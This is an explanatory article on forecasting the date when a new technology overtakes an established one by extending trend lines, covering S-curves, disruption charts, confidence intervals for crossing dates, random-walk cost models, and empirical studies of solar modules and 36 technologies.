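# Forecasting when a new method will overtake an established one by extending their trend lines

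## What the method is and where it came from

Extending trend lines is a way of predicting when a new method will become better than the established one. The forecaster collects past results for both methods on the same measure, draws a line through each set, and extends both lines to find the date when they meet. Typically, the new method is behind but improving faster. Management scholars have drawn charts like this since at least the 1980s, for products as different as disk drives and steel.

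The established method is the *incumbent*. The newer one is the *challenger*, which starts behind or has no published score at all. (Business writers mostly apply "incumbent" to a company. In this kind of forecast it is a method, and one company may own both.) The *metric* is the measure that scores them both, such as an error rate or a cost, and the points on the chart are usually *best-to-date scores*: the best result that any version of a method had published by a given date. The *gap* is the difference between the two methods' scores on one metric at one date. The *closing rate* is how much the gap shrinks per year, which is the difference between the two slopes. From these comes the *crossing date*:

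crossing date = present date + gap ÷ closing rate

Suppose the incumbent scores 90 on some test and gains 1 point a year, while the challenger scores 60 and gains 6. The gap is 30 points and closes by 5 points a year, so the lines meet in six years. If the incumbent gains 3 points a year instead, the gap closes by only 3 points a year and the lines meet in ten years, although the challenger has not slowed. If the two slopes are equal, the lines never meet. The date therefore depends on both methods, and a modest mistake about either slope can move it by years.

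In computing, it also matters whether a method is engineered or learned. An *engineered method* is one whose rules, features or equations people mainly wrote, such as a spam filter built on a list of suspicious phrases. A *learned method*, such as a spam filter trained on a million sorted messages, gets most of its behaviour from a training procedure that fits it to data. Many real systems mix the two. An engineered method tends to improve as specialists add to it. A learned method can also improve because someone supplies more data or a bigger computer, so the slope of its trend line may change for reasons that have little to do with the subject it works on.

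### From S-curves to trajectory charts

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, gave the idea its best-known early form in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort put into it and drew an S-shaped curve. As *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the book, early improvements are hard to make, later ones come more easily, and then progress levels off. A successor technology begins its own S-curve, often below the old one's current level, and an industry advances by jumping from one curve to the next.

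Foster presented the S-curve as a forecasting tool. He thought managers could foresee an established technology nearing its limit. In his view, once each further unit of effort produced less improvement, a company that depended on that technology should expect a challenge from a competitor whose newer technology was on its own S-curve. This warning is useful, but it doesn't predict when the new technology will overtake the old one, because the curve plots performance against effort rather than time.

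Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested the S-curve on the disk-drive industry in a pair of 1992 papers, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. He plotted the progress of drive components and found that the curve described the industry as a whole fairly well but was a much weaker guide for a single firm. Firms' curves flattened at different levels, with some firms getting far more out of the old components than others. A curve might therefore flatten because a firm believed the technology had matured, in which case the flattening is not independent evidence for that belief. The same problem applies to any forecast that extends an established method's trend line, because the line reflects how hard people were still working to improve the method as well as what the technology could do.

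Disk drives made a good test case because the records were detailed and the generations short. New drive architectures appeared six times, and by Christensen's count in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the dominant firm kept its lead into the next generation only twice. The book made the trajectory chart famous. The chart plots performance against time, with some lines showing the performance each technology supplies and others showing the performance that customers in a given part of the market demand. For disk drives, that demand was mainly for storage capacity.

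Christensen claimed that technologies often improve faster than customers' needs grow, so a product that is too weak for the main market today may be good enough for it in a few years. For instance, many companies that once bought mainframe computers found that desktop machines linked to file servers could do much of their work. He used the term "disruptive" for technologies that start out worse on the measure mainstream customers care about but are typically cheaper, smaller or more convenient, so other buyers adopt them first. By his account, a manager could foresee from the chart that such a product would become competitive in the main market.

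In Danneels's account of the framework in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, disruption happens where the challenger's line meets the line of mainstream demand, which is a slightly different crossing from the one in the formula above. The incumbent's line may be far above both. In the invented example, if customers need a score of 75 now and 1 point more each year, the challenger satisfies them after three years, when it scores 78 and the incumbent scores 93. It takes three more years to match the incumbent. A challenger can thus win a market while it is still the inferior method, so anyone who uses Christensen's charts to forecast when one method will outperform another is asking a different question from his.

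### Charts drawn after the event

Christensen recommended the charts for forecasting, calling them "the best method I know for identifying disruptive technologies" in a passage that Danneels quotes. Danneels, writing in 2004, was not persuaded, because all of Christensen's case studies concerned technologies that had succeeded. They left out potentially disruptive ventures that failed, such as the Iridium satellite telephone system. A reader who sees only the trend lines of successful technologies will conclude that a steep line starting below the established technology's will overtake it, and cannot check how often such lines flatten or stop.

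Hindsight adds to the problem of selection. Someone who draws the chart afterwards already knows which aspect of performance mattered and has the data for it, whereas someone who draws it beforehand must predict both what the market will demand and what the technologies will be able to supply. Danneels considers extrapolating past trends but observes that this may be very difficult for a young technology because it has so little history. He also passes on a suggestion from the strategy scholar Jay Barney that perhaps some firms simply made lucky choices of technology and observers came up with the rationale later. As a remedy, Danneels proposes assembling a sample of emerging technologies without regard to their eventual fate and following them all, probably over decades. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis later tested theories of this kind more broadly.

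*Identifying disruptive innovation in the IT sector* (Rouhani Zeidanloo and Špaček, 2025) repeats the objection that trajectories are considerably harder to plot before a disruption than after one. It proposes replacing trend lines with a set of indicators for scoring companies, such as a surge of new entrants or customers' reluctance to pay for further quality. The scores measure disruptive potential but don't predict when a disruption will happen.

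Christensen and colleagues respond with evidence that deserves some weight. They point to a 2004 book that made advance predictions for six industries; by their count, later events were consistent with the predictions in four. They also cite work by Michael Raynor on 48 ventures that the chip maker Intel had launched internally. Researchers who did not know the outcomes used the theory to predict which ventures would survive, with statistically significant success. Business students also improved at this task after basic instruction in the theory. Christensen and colleagues concede that the student experiment was small and that survival is a coarse stand-in for market leadership. The larger limitation for present purposes is that these tests predicted winners and survivors, and none, as described, compared a predicted crossing date with the actual one.

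Much of the remaining argument over disk drives has the same limitation. Danneels reports that David McKendrick and two co-authors disputed Christensen's history and found a clear pattern of leaders failing and newcomers winning in only one transition, the one to 5.25-inch drives. This is a serious dispute about what happened to companies, but it doesn't address whether anyone could have predicted when one type of drive would match another.

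The direct way to answer the hindsight objection is a *hindcast*, which is a forecast made as if from a past date, using only what was public then, and checked against what followed. For the test to be fair, the forecaster must set aside both the later results and the knowledge of which challenger to plot.

### Crossings in performance, in cost and in use

When people say that one technology will "overtake" another, they may mean any of three events, which can happen years apart. A crossing in performance happens when the challenger's best score passes the incumbent's on a chosen metric, a crossing in cost when the challenger delivers equal performance for less money, and a crossing in use when more people rely on the challenger than on the incumbent. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists performance, cost and adoption rate among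 the factors an analyst might plot against time, and notes that many technologies become disruptive merely by passing a tipping point in price or performance.

A new method can be better on some measure well before it is more widely used, as happened in home video. Danneels notes that the DVD had a better picture than the videocassette from the beginning. The National Research Council describes use shifting from nine to one in favour of the cassette to nine to one in favour of the disc in less than five years. Trend lines for picture quality would not have helped predict when that reversal would happen, because the DVD was already ahead.

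A forecaster who compares methods on cost must decide which cost to count. In Danneels's 2004 example, digital cameras cost more to buy than film cameras but less to use, so for someone who took a great many photographs they could already be ahead on total cost.

In actual use, a new method also tends to overtake an established one piecemeal. Christensen reports that steel minimills, the small plants that began with the cheapest products, had captured 40 percent of the North American market by the time he wrote. They had nearly all of the region's market for bars, rods and structural steel but were still the smaller supplier overall. Excavating machinery took twenty-five years to move from cables to hydraulics. A lack of other products can also hold a new method back. The National Research Council dates the microcomputer to 1970, but the spreadsheet program VisiCalc, which did much to spur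 its growth, came later. According to a summary by Christensen and colleagues, Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor argued in 2016 that the pace of substitution depends on how the old and new technologies both evolve, and on the components and complementary products around them.

The crossing in performance is the easiest of the three to forecast from published scores. To forecast when people will actually switch, a forecaster also has to estimate the delay after that crossing, which the performance lines don't show.

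### Time, computing power and data

Most forecasters put time on the horizontal axis because they are trying to predict a date, and because every published result has a date, while the money and labour spent on it are often kept private. Time also gives both methods a common scale.

A trend line plotted against time uses time as a stand-in for the work and money that people spend each year, so it can be expected to stay straight only while that spending follows its usual pattern. Foster addresses this directly by plotting against effort instead, but his approach requires a measure of effort and doesn't predict a date.

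The choice of horizontal axis arises again with learned methods, because their developers can often state how much computation or how many training examples went into a result. If the axis shows computation, the slope is the improvement per doubling of computation, and the challenger's line reaches the incumbent's score at an amount of computation instead of a date. Converting that amount into a date requires a second forecast, of how fast the computation devoted to the challenger will grow. For example, if the challenger needs 64 times its present computation, that is six doublings. The crossing is then six years away if computation doubles every year, or three years away if it doubles every six months.

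The advantage is that the forecaster can treat the two uncertainties separately. If a large laboratory takes up the challenger and multiplies its budget, the forecaster can bring the date forward without redrawing the performance line. One drawback is that an engineered incumbent may have no sensible position on an axis of training data, since nobody trains it. It appears as a horizontal line, which still moves up over time as people improve the method. A better training procedure also shifts the challenger's whole line, so that the same score needs less computation. When the axis is data, the forecaster also has to ask whether enough examples exist, which is easy to overlook on a chart against time.

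### What can go wrong before the crossing

Four difficulties recur when someone tries to do the arithmetic in advance.

- The challenger has few early results. A single score gives a gap but no slope, and two scores give a slope with nothing to check it against.
- Nobody knows which challenger to plot. Several candidates may be improving at once, and to choose the one that later won is to bring the hindsight objection back in by another door.
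- The metric does not hold still. Researchers replace one test with another, scores bunch near the top of the scale, or two reasonable measures put the methods in a different order.
- The incumbent leaves its line. Its developers may speed up under competition or lose interest and move away, and they may also adopt the challenger's technique, after which it is no longer clear what the two lines represent.

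## Calculating the crossing date and its margin of error

Let the incumbent's line be a + bt and the challenger's c + dt, where t is the year, a and c are the levels at year 0, and b and d are the yearly gains. The two methods are level when a + bt = c + dt. Solving for t gives the year in which the lines meet:

t = (a − c) ÷ (d − b)

The numerator is the gap at year 0 and the denominator is the closing rate. The forecaster can also measure the gap at the present date and count forward from there. This gives the same answer if the gap is read off the two fitted lines rather than taken from the latest scores, which may lie a little above or below the lines.

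Suppose an incumbent scores 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84 on a test in years 0 to 4. A challenger appears in year 2 and scores 60, 66 and 69 in years 2 to 4. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the line and the scores. The incumbent's line is 80 + t, where t is the year, and it passes through every point. The challenger's line has a slope of 4.5 and passes through its average score, 65, in year 3. In year 4 the lines are at 84 and 69.5, a gap of 14.5 points. The gap closes by 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 points a year, so the lines meet about 4.1 years later, at year 8.1.

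Now change only the challenger's last score, by three points in either direction:

| Challenger's score in year 4 | Challenger's slope | Closing rate | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 6.0 | 5.0 | year 6.4 |
| 69 | 4.5 | 3.5 | year 8.1 |
| 66 | 3.0 | 2.0 | year 12.5 |

Three extra points on the last score bring the crossing forward by 1.7 years, while three fewer put it back by 4.4. The error is lopsided because the closing rate is in the denominator. Taking 1.5 points a year off a closing rate of 3.5 lengthens the wait much more than adding 1.5 shortens it, and this imbalance grows as the rate approaches zero. The lines meet in year 43 if the last score is 63, but at 62 they are parallel and never meet. A margin of "year 8, give or take three years" therefore hides most of the risk that the crossing comes late or not at all.

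GraphPad's *Why is the 95% confidence interval of the X intercept* describes the same asymmetry for the date at which a single fitted line reaches a fixed level. The asymmetry is very noticeable with a few scattered points, which is usually all a new method has, and almost disappears with many points and little scatter.

### When to take logarithms first

A straight line assumes that a method changes by the same amount every year, but many measures, often including costs and error rates, change by a roughly constant percentage. For these, the forecaster should take the logarithm of each value before fitting, because a constant percentage change becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The crossing formula stays the same, but the gap is now the logarithm of the ratio between the two methods' values, and the closing rate is the difference between the slopes of the two fitted lines.

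Logarithms also help with scores that have a ceiling. A straight line fitted to the percentage of correct answers will eventually pass 100, but a line fitted to the logarithm of the error rate never predicts an error rate below zero. Logarithms make no sense for a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as temperature in degrees Celsius.

The choice of scale can affect the crossing date more than any single result. If the invented scores are percentages of correct answers, the incumbent's error rate falls from 20 to 16 percent and the challenger's goes from 40 to 34 to 31. Lines through the logarithms of these error rates meet at year 13.0, almost five years later than lines through the scores themselves. Eight data points are far too few to show which scale is right. The forecaster has to choose based on how similar measures have behaved over longer periods, and it is better to report both dates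 when they differ this much.

### A confidence interval for the date

The crossing date depends on the ratio of two estimates, the gap between the lines and the rate at which it is closing. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that if the denominator follows a normal distribution, the ratio has neither an expected value nor a variance, because denominators close to zero produce ratios so large that the average does not converge. A forecaster who fits two lines with normal errors therefore cannot, strictly speaking, give an average crossing date or a standard error for it.

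The standard solution is a theorem that the statistician Edgar Fieller published in the 1940s. Pharmacologists use it to estimate how potent a drug is relative to a standard preparation, which is also a ratio of two uncertain quantities. Marvin Kastenbaum gave the version for the point where two fitted lines meet in a short 1959 paper in the journal *Biometrics*. The method avoids the ratio by testing one date at a time:

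1. Pick a trial date. If the true lines cross on that date, the true gap on that date is zero.
2. Read the estimated gap on the trial date off the two fitted lines, and calculate its standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically stray by chance.
3. Divide the estimated gap by its standard error. If the result is too large to put down to chance at the 95% level, discard the date. Otherwise keep it.
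4. Repeat for every possible date. The dates that survive are the 95% confidence set.

The condition in step 3 is a quadratic inequality, so solving it gives the limits of the set without testing the dates one by one.

In the invented example, the incumbent's scores lie exactly on a line, so the simplest approach is to treat that line as known and attribute all the error to the challenger. The challenger's line misses its three scores by −0.5, +1 and −0.5, and the squares of these misses add up to 1.5. Fitting the line's level and slope uses up two of the three data points, which leaves one degree of freedom, so the estimated variance of the scatter is 1.5 ÷ 1 = 1.5. The standard error of the slope is therefore √(1.5 ÷ 2) = 0.87.

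So far the fit looks excellent. The line accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the challenger's scores (an R-squared of 0.96). But R-squared describes how closely the line follows the past scores, and any three scores that rise fairly steadily will produce a high value. With three points it has to exceed 0.99 before the slope itself is distinguishable from zero at the 95% level. The reason is the single degree of freedom. With a great deal of data, a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. With one degree of freedom it extends 12.7, because one leftover observation is a very poor guide to how large the scatter really is. The interval for the closing rate is therefore

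3.5 ± 12.7 × 0.87 = 3.5 ± 11.0

or from −7.5 to 14.5 points a year. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with lines that never meet, and also with lines that are moving apart.

The interval for the date then has no upper limit. Let h be the number of years between the trial date and year 3, the middle of the challenger's record. The estimated gap is 18 − 3.5h, and its standard error is √(1.5 × (1/3 + h²/2)). Far into the future both grow in proportion to h, so the size of the gap divided by its standard error approaches 3.5 ÷ 0.87, or about 4. The test discards only dates on which this quotient exceeds 12.7, so it discards no distant date. Solving the quadratic shows that the test rules out only the years from about 0.8 to 4.0. It keeps every later date and every date before year 0.8, when the challenger did not yet exist. Those early dates correspond to lines that met in the past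 and have been diverging since. The three scores therefore show little more than that the challenger has not caught up yet.

Franz distinguishes three possible outcomes of Fieller's method. If the denominator differs significantly from zero, the confidence set is an ordinary interval with two ends. If it doesn't, the set is unbounded and excludes either a limited range of values, as here, or none. Franz treats the unbounded outcomes as informative because they show that the data constrain the ratio little or not at all at the chosen confidence level.

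The delta method is the most common of the methods that always return an earliest and a latest date. It approximates the ratio by a straight-line function and attaches a symmetric margin. In the invented example it gives a standard error of 1.3 years, so a forecaster who applied the usual two standard errors would announce a crossing between years 5.6 and 10.7. That range ignores both the tiny sample and the possibility that the lines are parallel. Franz cites a general result by Gleser and Hwang that any method that cannot give unbounded limits for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. Practitioners often use such methods anyway, according to *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), perhaps mainly because Fieller's sets do not look like normal confidence intervals. The delta method is a good approximation when the denominator is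 known precisely, which for a crossing date means that both slopes rest on plenty of consistent results. Some published forecasts do attach a confidence interval to the date, including one for language models matching expert human forecasters.

The first few additional scores narrow the interval quickly. If the challenger published a fourth score in year 5 that left its fitted line and the size of its scatter unchanged, the multiplier would fall from 12.7 to 4.3 and the interval for the date would run from year 6.2 to year 17.8. The interval would then be bounded at both ends, though still wide and lopsided around year 8.1.

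The forecaster can also get a bounded interval from the original three scores by assuming that the scatter is the same around both lines, as Zacks (1978) did for a related two-line problem in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Linear Combinations of Two Inverse Linear Regression Parameters*. The forecaster can then pool all eight points, which leaves four degrees of freedom and gives an interval from year 6.7 to year 11.4. But nearly all of the added precision comes from the established method's scores. The calculation treats the new method as equally regular, though a new method with few users and fast-changing designs is likely to be more erratic than an established one.

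### Errors that accumulate

Fieller's method, as applied above, assumes that each year's score scatters independently around a fixed line, so that a bad year has no effect on the next one. For many technologies this is doubtful. When a factory finds a cheaper process, the saving is still there the following year, and a permanent rise in the cost of materials is too. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's value is last year's value plus a constant drift μ plus a random shock:

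yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, and the drift μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks n are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance K². Every shock permanently changes y, so the forecast starts from the latest cost, even if that is off the old trend line. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes in y and adds it once for each of the τ years ahead.

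Two things can then go wrong. The first is that the estimated drift differs from the true one. The average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, this contributes τ² × K²/m to the variance of the forecast. New shocks also arrive during the τ years of the forecast. They are independent of each other and each has variance K², so they contribute τK². Past shocks determine the error in the drift and future shocks determine the rest, so the two contributions are independent and simply add:

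forecast variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes, the variance is 1.2K² one year ahead, 10K² five years ahead and 100K² twenty years ahead. New shocks contribute most of the variance at short horizons. Beyond m years the uncertain drift contributes more, and only a longer record can reduce that error. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. Measured in units of the estimated K, the errors follow Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Their average square is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5. With three past changes or fewer, the average is infinite.

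Turning two such forecasts into a crossing forecast takes one more step. Let the expected lead be the closing rate times τ, minus today's gap, all in logarithms. If the shocks to the two technologies are independent, the variance of the lead is the sum of the two forecast variances. The probability that the challenger is cheaper after τ years is then

P = Φ(expected lead ÷ standard deviation of the lead)

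where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. On the date when the two lines meet, the expected lead is zero and the probability is exactly 50 percent. More noise in either technology doesn't move that date. It flattens the curve of probability on both sides, so the challenger has a better chance of being ahead early and a better chance of still being behind late.

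This gives the forecaster the probability that the challenger is ahead at each date, instead of an interval for the crossing date, and so avoids dividing by an uncertain rate. In the invented example, the random walk starts from the challenger's actual score of 69, and the lines meet at year 8.3. With only two past changes and Student's t in place of the normal distribution, the probability that the challenger is ahead rises to about 75 percent by year 12 but never passes 87 percent. The remaining 13 percent reflects the possibility that the true closing rate is zero or negative, which also left Fieller's interval unbounded.

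### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting the costs of 53 technologies. Most were industrial chemicals, but the list also included transistors, DRAM, DNA sequencing, beer, milk and acrylic fibre. Starting from each possible past year, they estimated a technology's drift from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast its cost for every later year in the record, up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated K so that they could plot errors for volatile and steady technologies on one chart.

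The errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the basic model's average squared errors were only about half of those in the hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of a year of unusually fast progress to precede another one. Adding one autocorrelation parameter, shared by all 53 technologies, brought the predicted errors into line with the observed ones across nearly all horizons. They chose the value, 0.63, because it matched the errors. The average of the values estimated directly from the individual records was only about 0.25, and using it gave predicted errors that were too small. The corrected margins are therefore partly calibrated to past errors. This is reasonable for practical forecasting, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made without adjustment.

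Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to sixteen yearly changes, the most that could be tested with the data. This suggests that rates of progress change seldom enough for old data to stay useful. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with K rising almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so although a fast challenger may close the gap sooner, its trend line is harder to extend. Forecasts more than eleven years ahead tended to be optimistic, with costs falling slightly more slowly than predicted, although few technologies had records long enough to test this well.

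These results have a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond started from 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, among them nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster working at the time would not have known which ones to drop. The hindcasts therefore show how well one can forecast technologies that kept improving, and they leave out some cases in which a forecaster would have extended a promising early trend and been wrong. Farmer and Lafond also give a formula for the probability that one technology undercuts another, but they hindcast only single technologies, not pairs, so the assumption that the two sets of shocks are independent remains untested. It would not hold for two technologies that share a raw material or a factory process.

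### Solar modules against a steady competitor

Farmer and Lafond's worked example is the photovoltaic module, or solar panel, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Its price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, with a K of 0.15 estimated from 33 yearly changes. They compared it with a hypothetical incumbent technology whose cost was a third of solar's in 2013 and stayed flat on average. They based the flat trend on coal, whose inflation-adjusted price had fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend.

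The gap is the logarithm of 3, or 1.10, and it closes by 0.10 a year, so the lines meet after 11 years, in 2024. If the competitor's cost stays constant, their formula with the autocorrelation correction gives solar a 10 percent chance of being cheaper in 2018, 50 percent in 2024, 72 percent in 2030 and 90 percent in about 2045. The 10 percent mark comes six years before the central date and the 90 percent mark about 21 years after it. The forecast is lopsided, as in the invented example, even with a slope estimated from 33 years of data.

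Solar module prices have since fallen below a third of their 2013 level, or $0.27 in 2013 dollars, and did so no later than the central forecast. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives a 2019 price of $0.38 in 2019 dollars, which was still above that mark after allowing for inflation. Human Progress, quoting an annual industry roadmap, puts the price at about $0.09 at the end of 2025, roughly a cent more than a year before, so the price passed the mark between 2019 and the end of 2024. It has stayed well below since. *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026) reports that the benchmark for Chinese export modules from OPIS, an agency that assesses commodity prices, was $0.109 in late July 2026. *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026) reports that mainstream export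 prices edged lower in November as manufacturers cleared their stocks.

The forecast crossing date was about right, but the forecast price was much too high. In 2013 dollars, extending the 2013 trend gives a price of $0.25 for 2025, while the actual price was about $0.07, a little more than a quarter of the forecast. The actual price was still within two standard deviations of the forecast, a range of about $0.05 to $1.27. Because that range is so wide, the result only mildly supports the model.

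The low price also overstates how far the technology itself has improved. The roadmap attributes the falls of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports International Renewable Energy Agency figures in which prices dropped dramatically between 2022 and 2025, then held fairly steady into early 2026. Analysts in Shanghai Metals Market's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (October 2026) judged that Chinese prices were already close to most manufacturers' cash costs. When sellers have given up most of their margin, falling prices are no longer a good measure of falling costs.

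This forecast also used an imaginary competitor with a fixed price. Farmer and Lafond said they were not forecasting the full cost of solar electricity, which depends on installation, interest rates, sunshine and eventually storage. They lacked consistent historical data for those parts of the system.

### Running a hindcast

Farmer and Lafond could make thousands of hindcasts because their technologies had long yearly records in a single unit. A learned method that is about to overtake an engineered one typically has only a handful of published results, on tests that researchers revise or abandon. The steps for calculating its crossing date are similar, but they require stricter rules about what counts as data.

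1. Choose a cut-off date before the crossing. The reason for choosing it should not depend on how the story ended. The end of the year before the crossing is a natural choice, and earlier dates show how much warning was available.
2. Keep only results that were public by that date. What matters is when a result appeared, so a score that a laboratory obtained in private, or that someone later calculated for an old system, does not count. Both methods' results must be on the same metric, and on the same version of the test.
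3. For each method, work out the best-to-date score at each point in time.
4. Fit a straight line to each series, after taking logarithms if the metric is a cost or an error rate, and calculate the gap, the closing rate and the crossing date.
5. Report the crossing date with whatever margin of error the data support, or report that none can be calculated.
6. Compare the result with what happened.

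Step 5 allows for failure, which is common. A challenger with fewer than two scores on the incumbent's metric has no slope to extend. Two scores give a date but no margin, and three allow a margin that may be as uninformative as the one in the invented example. If the closing rate is zero or negative, the forecast should be that current trends don't lead to a crossing. These outcomes belong in the record with the successful dates, because a collection of hindcasts that omits them will make the method look more useful than it was.

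Step 3 causes a statistical problem because best-to-date scores, which can only improve or stay the same, aren't independent of each other. Suppose a challenger's best new result in each of five years is 60, 66, 64, 63 and 69. The best-to-date scores are 60, 66, 66, 66 and 69. The three 66s are the same result, so any luck in it affects all three points. Least squares can still fit a line to these scores, but the standard error formulas treat them as five independent observations when there are only three results. Keeping only the years that set a new best would remove the repeats, but it would also discard the two years without progress, which may be the first sign that the challenger is slowing down.

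Records also depend on how many teams are trying. If the results of equally good teams are normally distributed around the same average, the best of ten teams will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A new method's records can therefore keep rising as more teams adopt it, even if the typical system gets no better, and the trend will flatten once the number of teams stops growing.

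Neighbouring records share errors, so they contain less information than the same number of independent records would, and Fieller's formula will usually produce too narrow an interval from them. Treating that interval as the smallest plausible margin of error is safer.

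## How often challengers overtake: 36 technologies in seven markets

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts covered technologies that kept getting cheaper, and Christensen's case studies covered technologies that succeeded, so neither shows how often challengers overtake established technologies. Estimating that requires listing challengers regardless of their outcomes, then counting how many overtook the established technology. The marketing scholars Sood and Tellis (2010) did this for seven markets in *Demystifying Disruption*. They included all 36 technologies that had ever gone on sale in those markets, even those that never got beyond a niche.

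They define a technology as a platform based on its own scientific principle. A better filament therefore counts as progress within incandescent lighting, while the light-emitting diode (LED) is a separate technology. Within each market they scored all the technologies on one primary measure, chosen because it mattered to mainstream buyers:

| Market | Technologies | Primary measure |
|---|---|---|
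| Electric lighting | 5 | Lumens per watt |
| Data transfer | 3 | Bits per second |
| Computer memory | 9 | Megabytes per square inch |
| Computer printers | 5 | Dots per square inch |
| Display monitors | 6 | Pixels per square inch |
| Music recording | 5 | Megabytes per square inch |
| Painkillers | 3 | Number of patients treated for one to benefit |

A technology's score in a given year is the score of its best commercial product to date. The data cover 1,942 technology-years (one technology followed for one year), and the markets' histories range from 53 years for printers to 127 for lighting.

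In this study, "technology disruption" happens when a new technology passes the dominant one on the primary measure of performance. The dominant technology is whichever performed best when the new one entered the market. Sood and Tellis separately count "firm disruption", which happens when a company selling the new technology gains a larger market share than the leading company selling the old one.

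The percentages and forecast errors below are from the 2010 working paper. The published version, also called *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis 2011, *Marketing Science*), covers the same 36 technologies and seven markets, and its abstract repeats the main conclusions.

### Entering ahead and entering behind

Of the 36 technologies, 20 (55 percent) overtook the established technology in performance, and 8 of those (22 percent of the 36) also displaced the leading firm. The other 16 caused no disruption.

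The working paper classes 17 technologies as behind the dominant technology when they entered, and only 6 of them went on to overtake it. That is about one in three, which is the more relevant base rate for forecasting whether a challenger that is behind will catch up. The 55 percent figure is unsuitable for this because more than half of the technologies were already ahead when they entered and had no gap to close.

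The figure is rough because the 36 include the first technology in each market, which had no rival when it appeared, and the working paper counts at least one of these, the incandescent bulb, among those that entered behind. The study leaves out technologies that never went on sale, so the rate for challengers still in the laboratory is probably lower.

Some of the technologies may not have overtaken yet. LED lighting had been on sale for about three decades but had not taken the lead when the lighting record ended in 2000. Sood and Tellis checked for this by splitting the sample at 1960. Of the 18 older technologies, 8 had caused technology disruption, compared with 12 of the 18 newer ones. The newer group had a higher rate despite having had less time, so lack of time cannot be the whole reason that some technologies had not overtaken.

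The count also depends on the measure. When Sood and Tellis scored printers on resolution per dollar instead of resolution alone, they found only one disruption in that market, when inkjet printers passed dot-matrix printers in 1987.

### Lamps that changed places

Four cases, two in computer memory and two in lighting, had more than one crossing. The formula for the crossing date cannot represent this, because two straight lines with different slopes meet exactly once.

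In lighting, arc-discharge lamps pass electricity through gas at high pressure, and gas-discharge lamps do so at low pressure. Both had better efficacy (more light per watt) than the dominant technology when they entered the market. Cooper Hewitt introduced arc-discharge lamps in 1908, almost thirty years after Edison's incandescent bulb. The date when Philips introduced gas-discharge lamps is uncertain. The working paper gives 1908 for these too, but *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) gives 1932.

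Gas-discharge lamps then stagnated for many years. Arc-discharge lamps improved more often and overtook them. After almost twenty years, a substantial improvement in gas-discharge lamps put them back in front.

A forecaster extending the two lines might have predicted the first of these crossings quite well, since one technology was flat and the other was rising towards it. The same forecaster would have missed the second, because just before the spurt, gas-discharge lamps were behind and had a slope of about zero. The lines were moving apart, so the formula would have given no future crossing date.

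Incandescent bulbs dominated sales for decades while more efficient lamps were available, so a shopkeeper could not have used either crossing to decide what to stock.

Display monitors may be another example. Sood and colleagues report that liquid-crystal displays first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and passed them decisively in 2001. The working paper counts no repeated crossing in that market, so its total of four depends on the details of the data. Rival chess engines later changed places too.

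### Extending a line through jumps

The uneven way these technologies improved helps explain the repeated crossings. Most had many periods with no improvement, followed by large spurts. Sood and Tellis had found the same pattern in a smaller 2005 study of 14 technologies. Neither a straight line nor Foster's S-curve fits this pattern.

Part of the pattern comes from measuring performance by the best product on sale. That measure improves only when a company launches a better product, so the record is flat between launches even if engineers are making steady progress in private. But anyone forecasting from public results has the same kind of record.

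Suppose an incumbent stays at 100 points while a challenger starts at 40 and gains 20 points every eight years, in a single jump each time. The challenger draws level in year 24. A forecaster who fits a line to the last five yearly scores gets a different answer depending on when the forecast is made:

| Year of forecast | Challenger's last five scores | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | Never |
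| 10 | 40, 40, 60, 60, 60 | Year 16 |
| 15 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | Never |

A longer record helps, because the jumps and flat periods partly average out. But a line fitted to all the scores up to year 23 still puts the crossing between years 29 and 30, when it actually comes in year 24. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model would also work poorly on data like these, because the yearly changes in a series that is usually flat and occasionally jumps are far from normally distributed.

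Sood and colleagues tested extrapolation on data from 25 technologies, many of them also in the earlier study. They set aside the last five years of data for each technology, fitted several models to the earlier years, and compared the predictions with what happened. An exponential trend, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, had a median error of 0.45 on the study's scale. Assuming that each technology would stay at its last known level gave a median error of 0.24. They had already shifted the exponential curves to start from the last known score, so a poor starting level does not explain the difference. Adding information to the exponential model, such as the number of competing technologies, reduced its error to 0.30, which was still worse than predicting no change.

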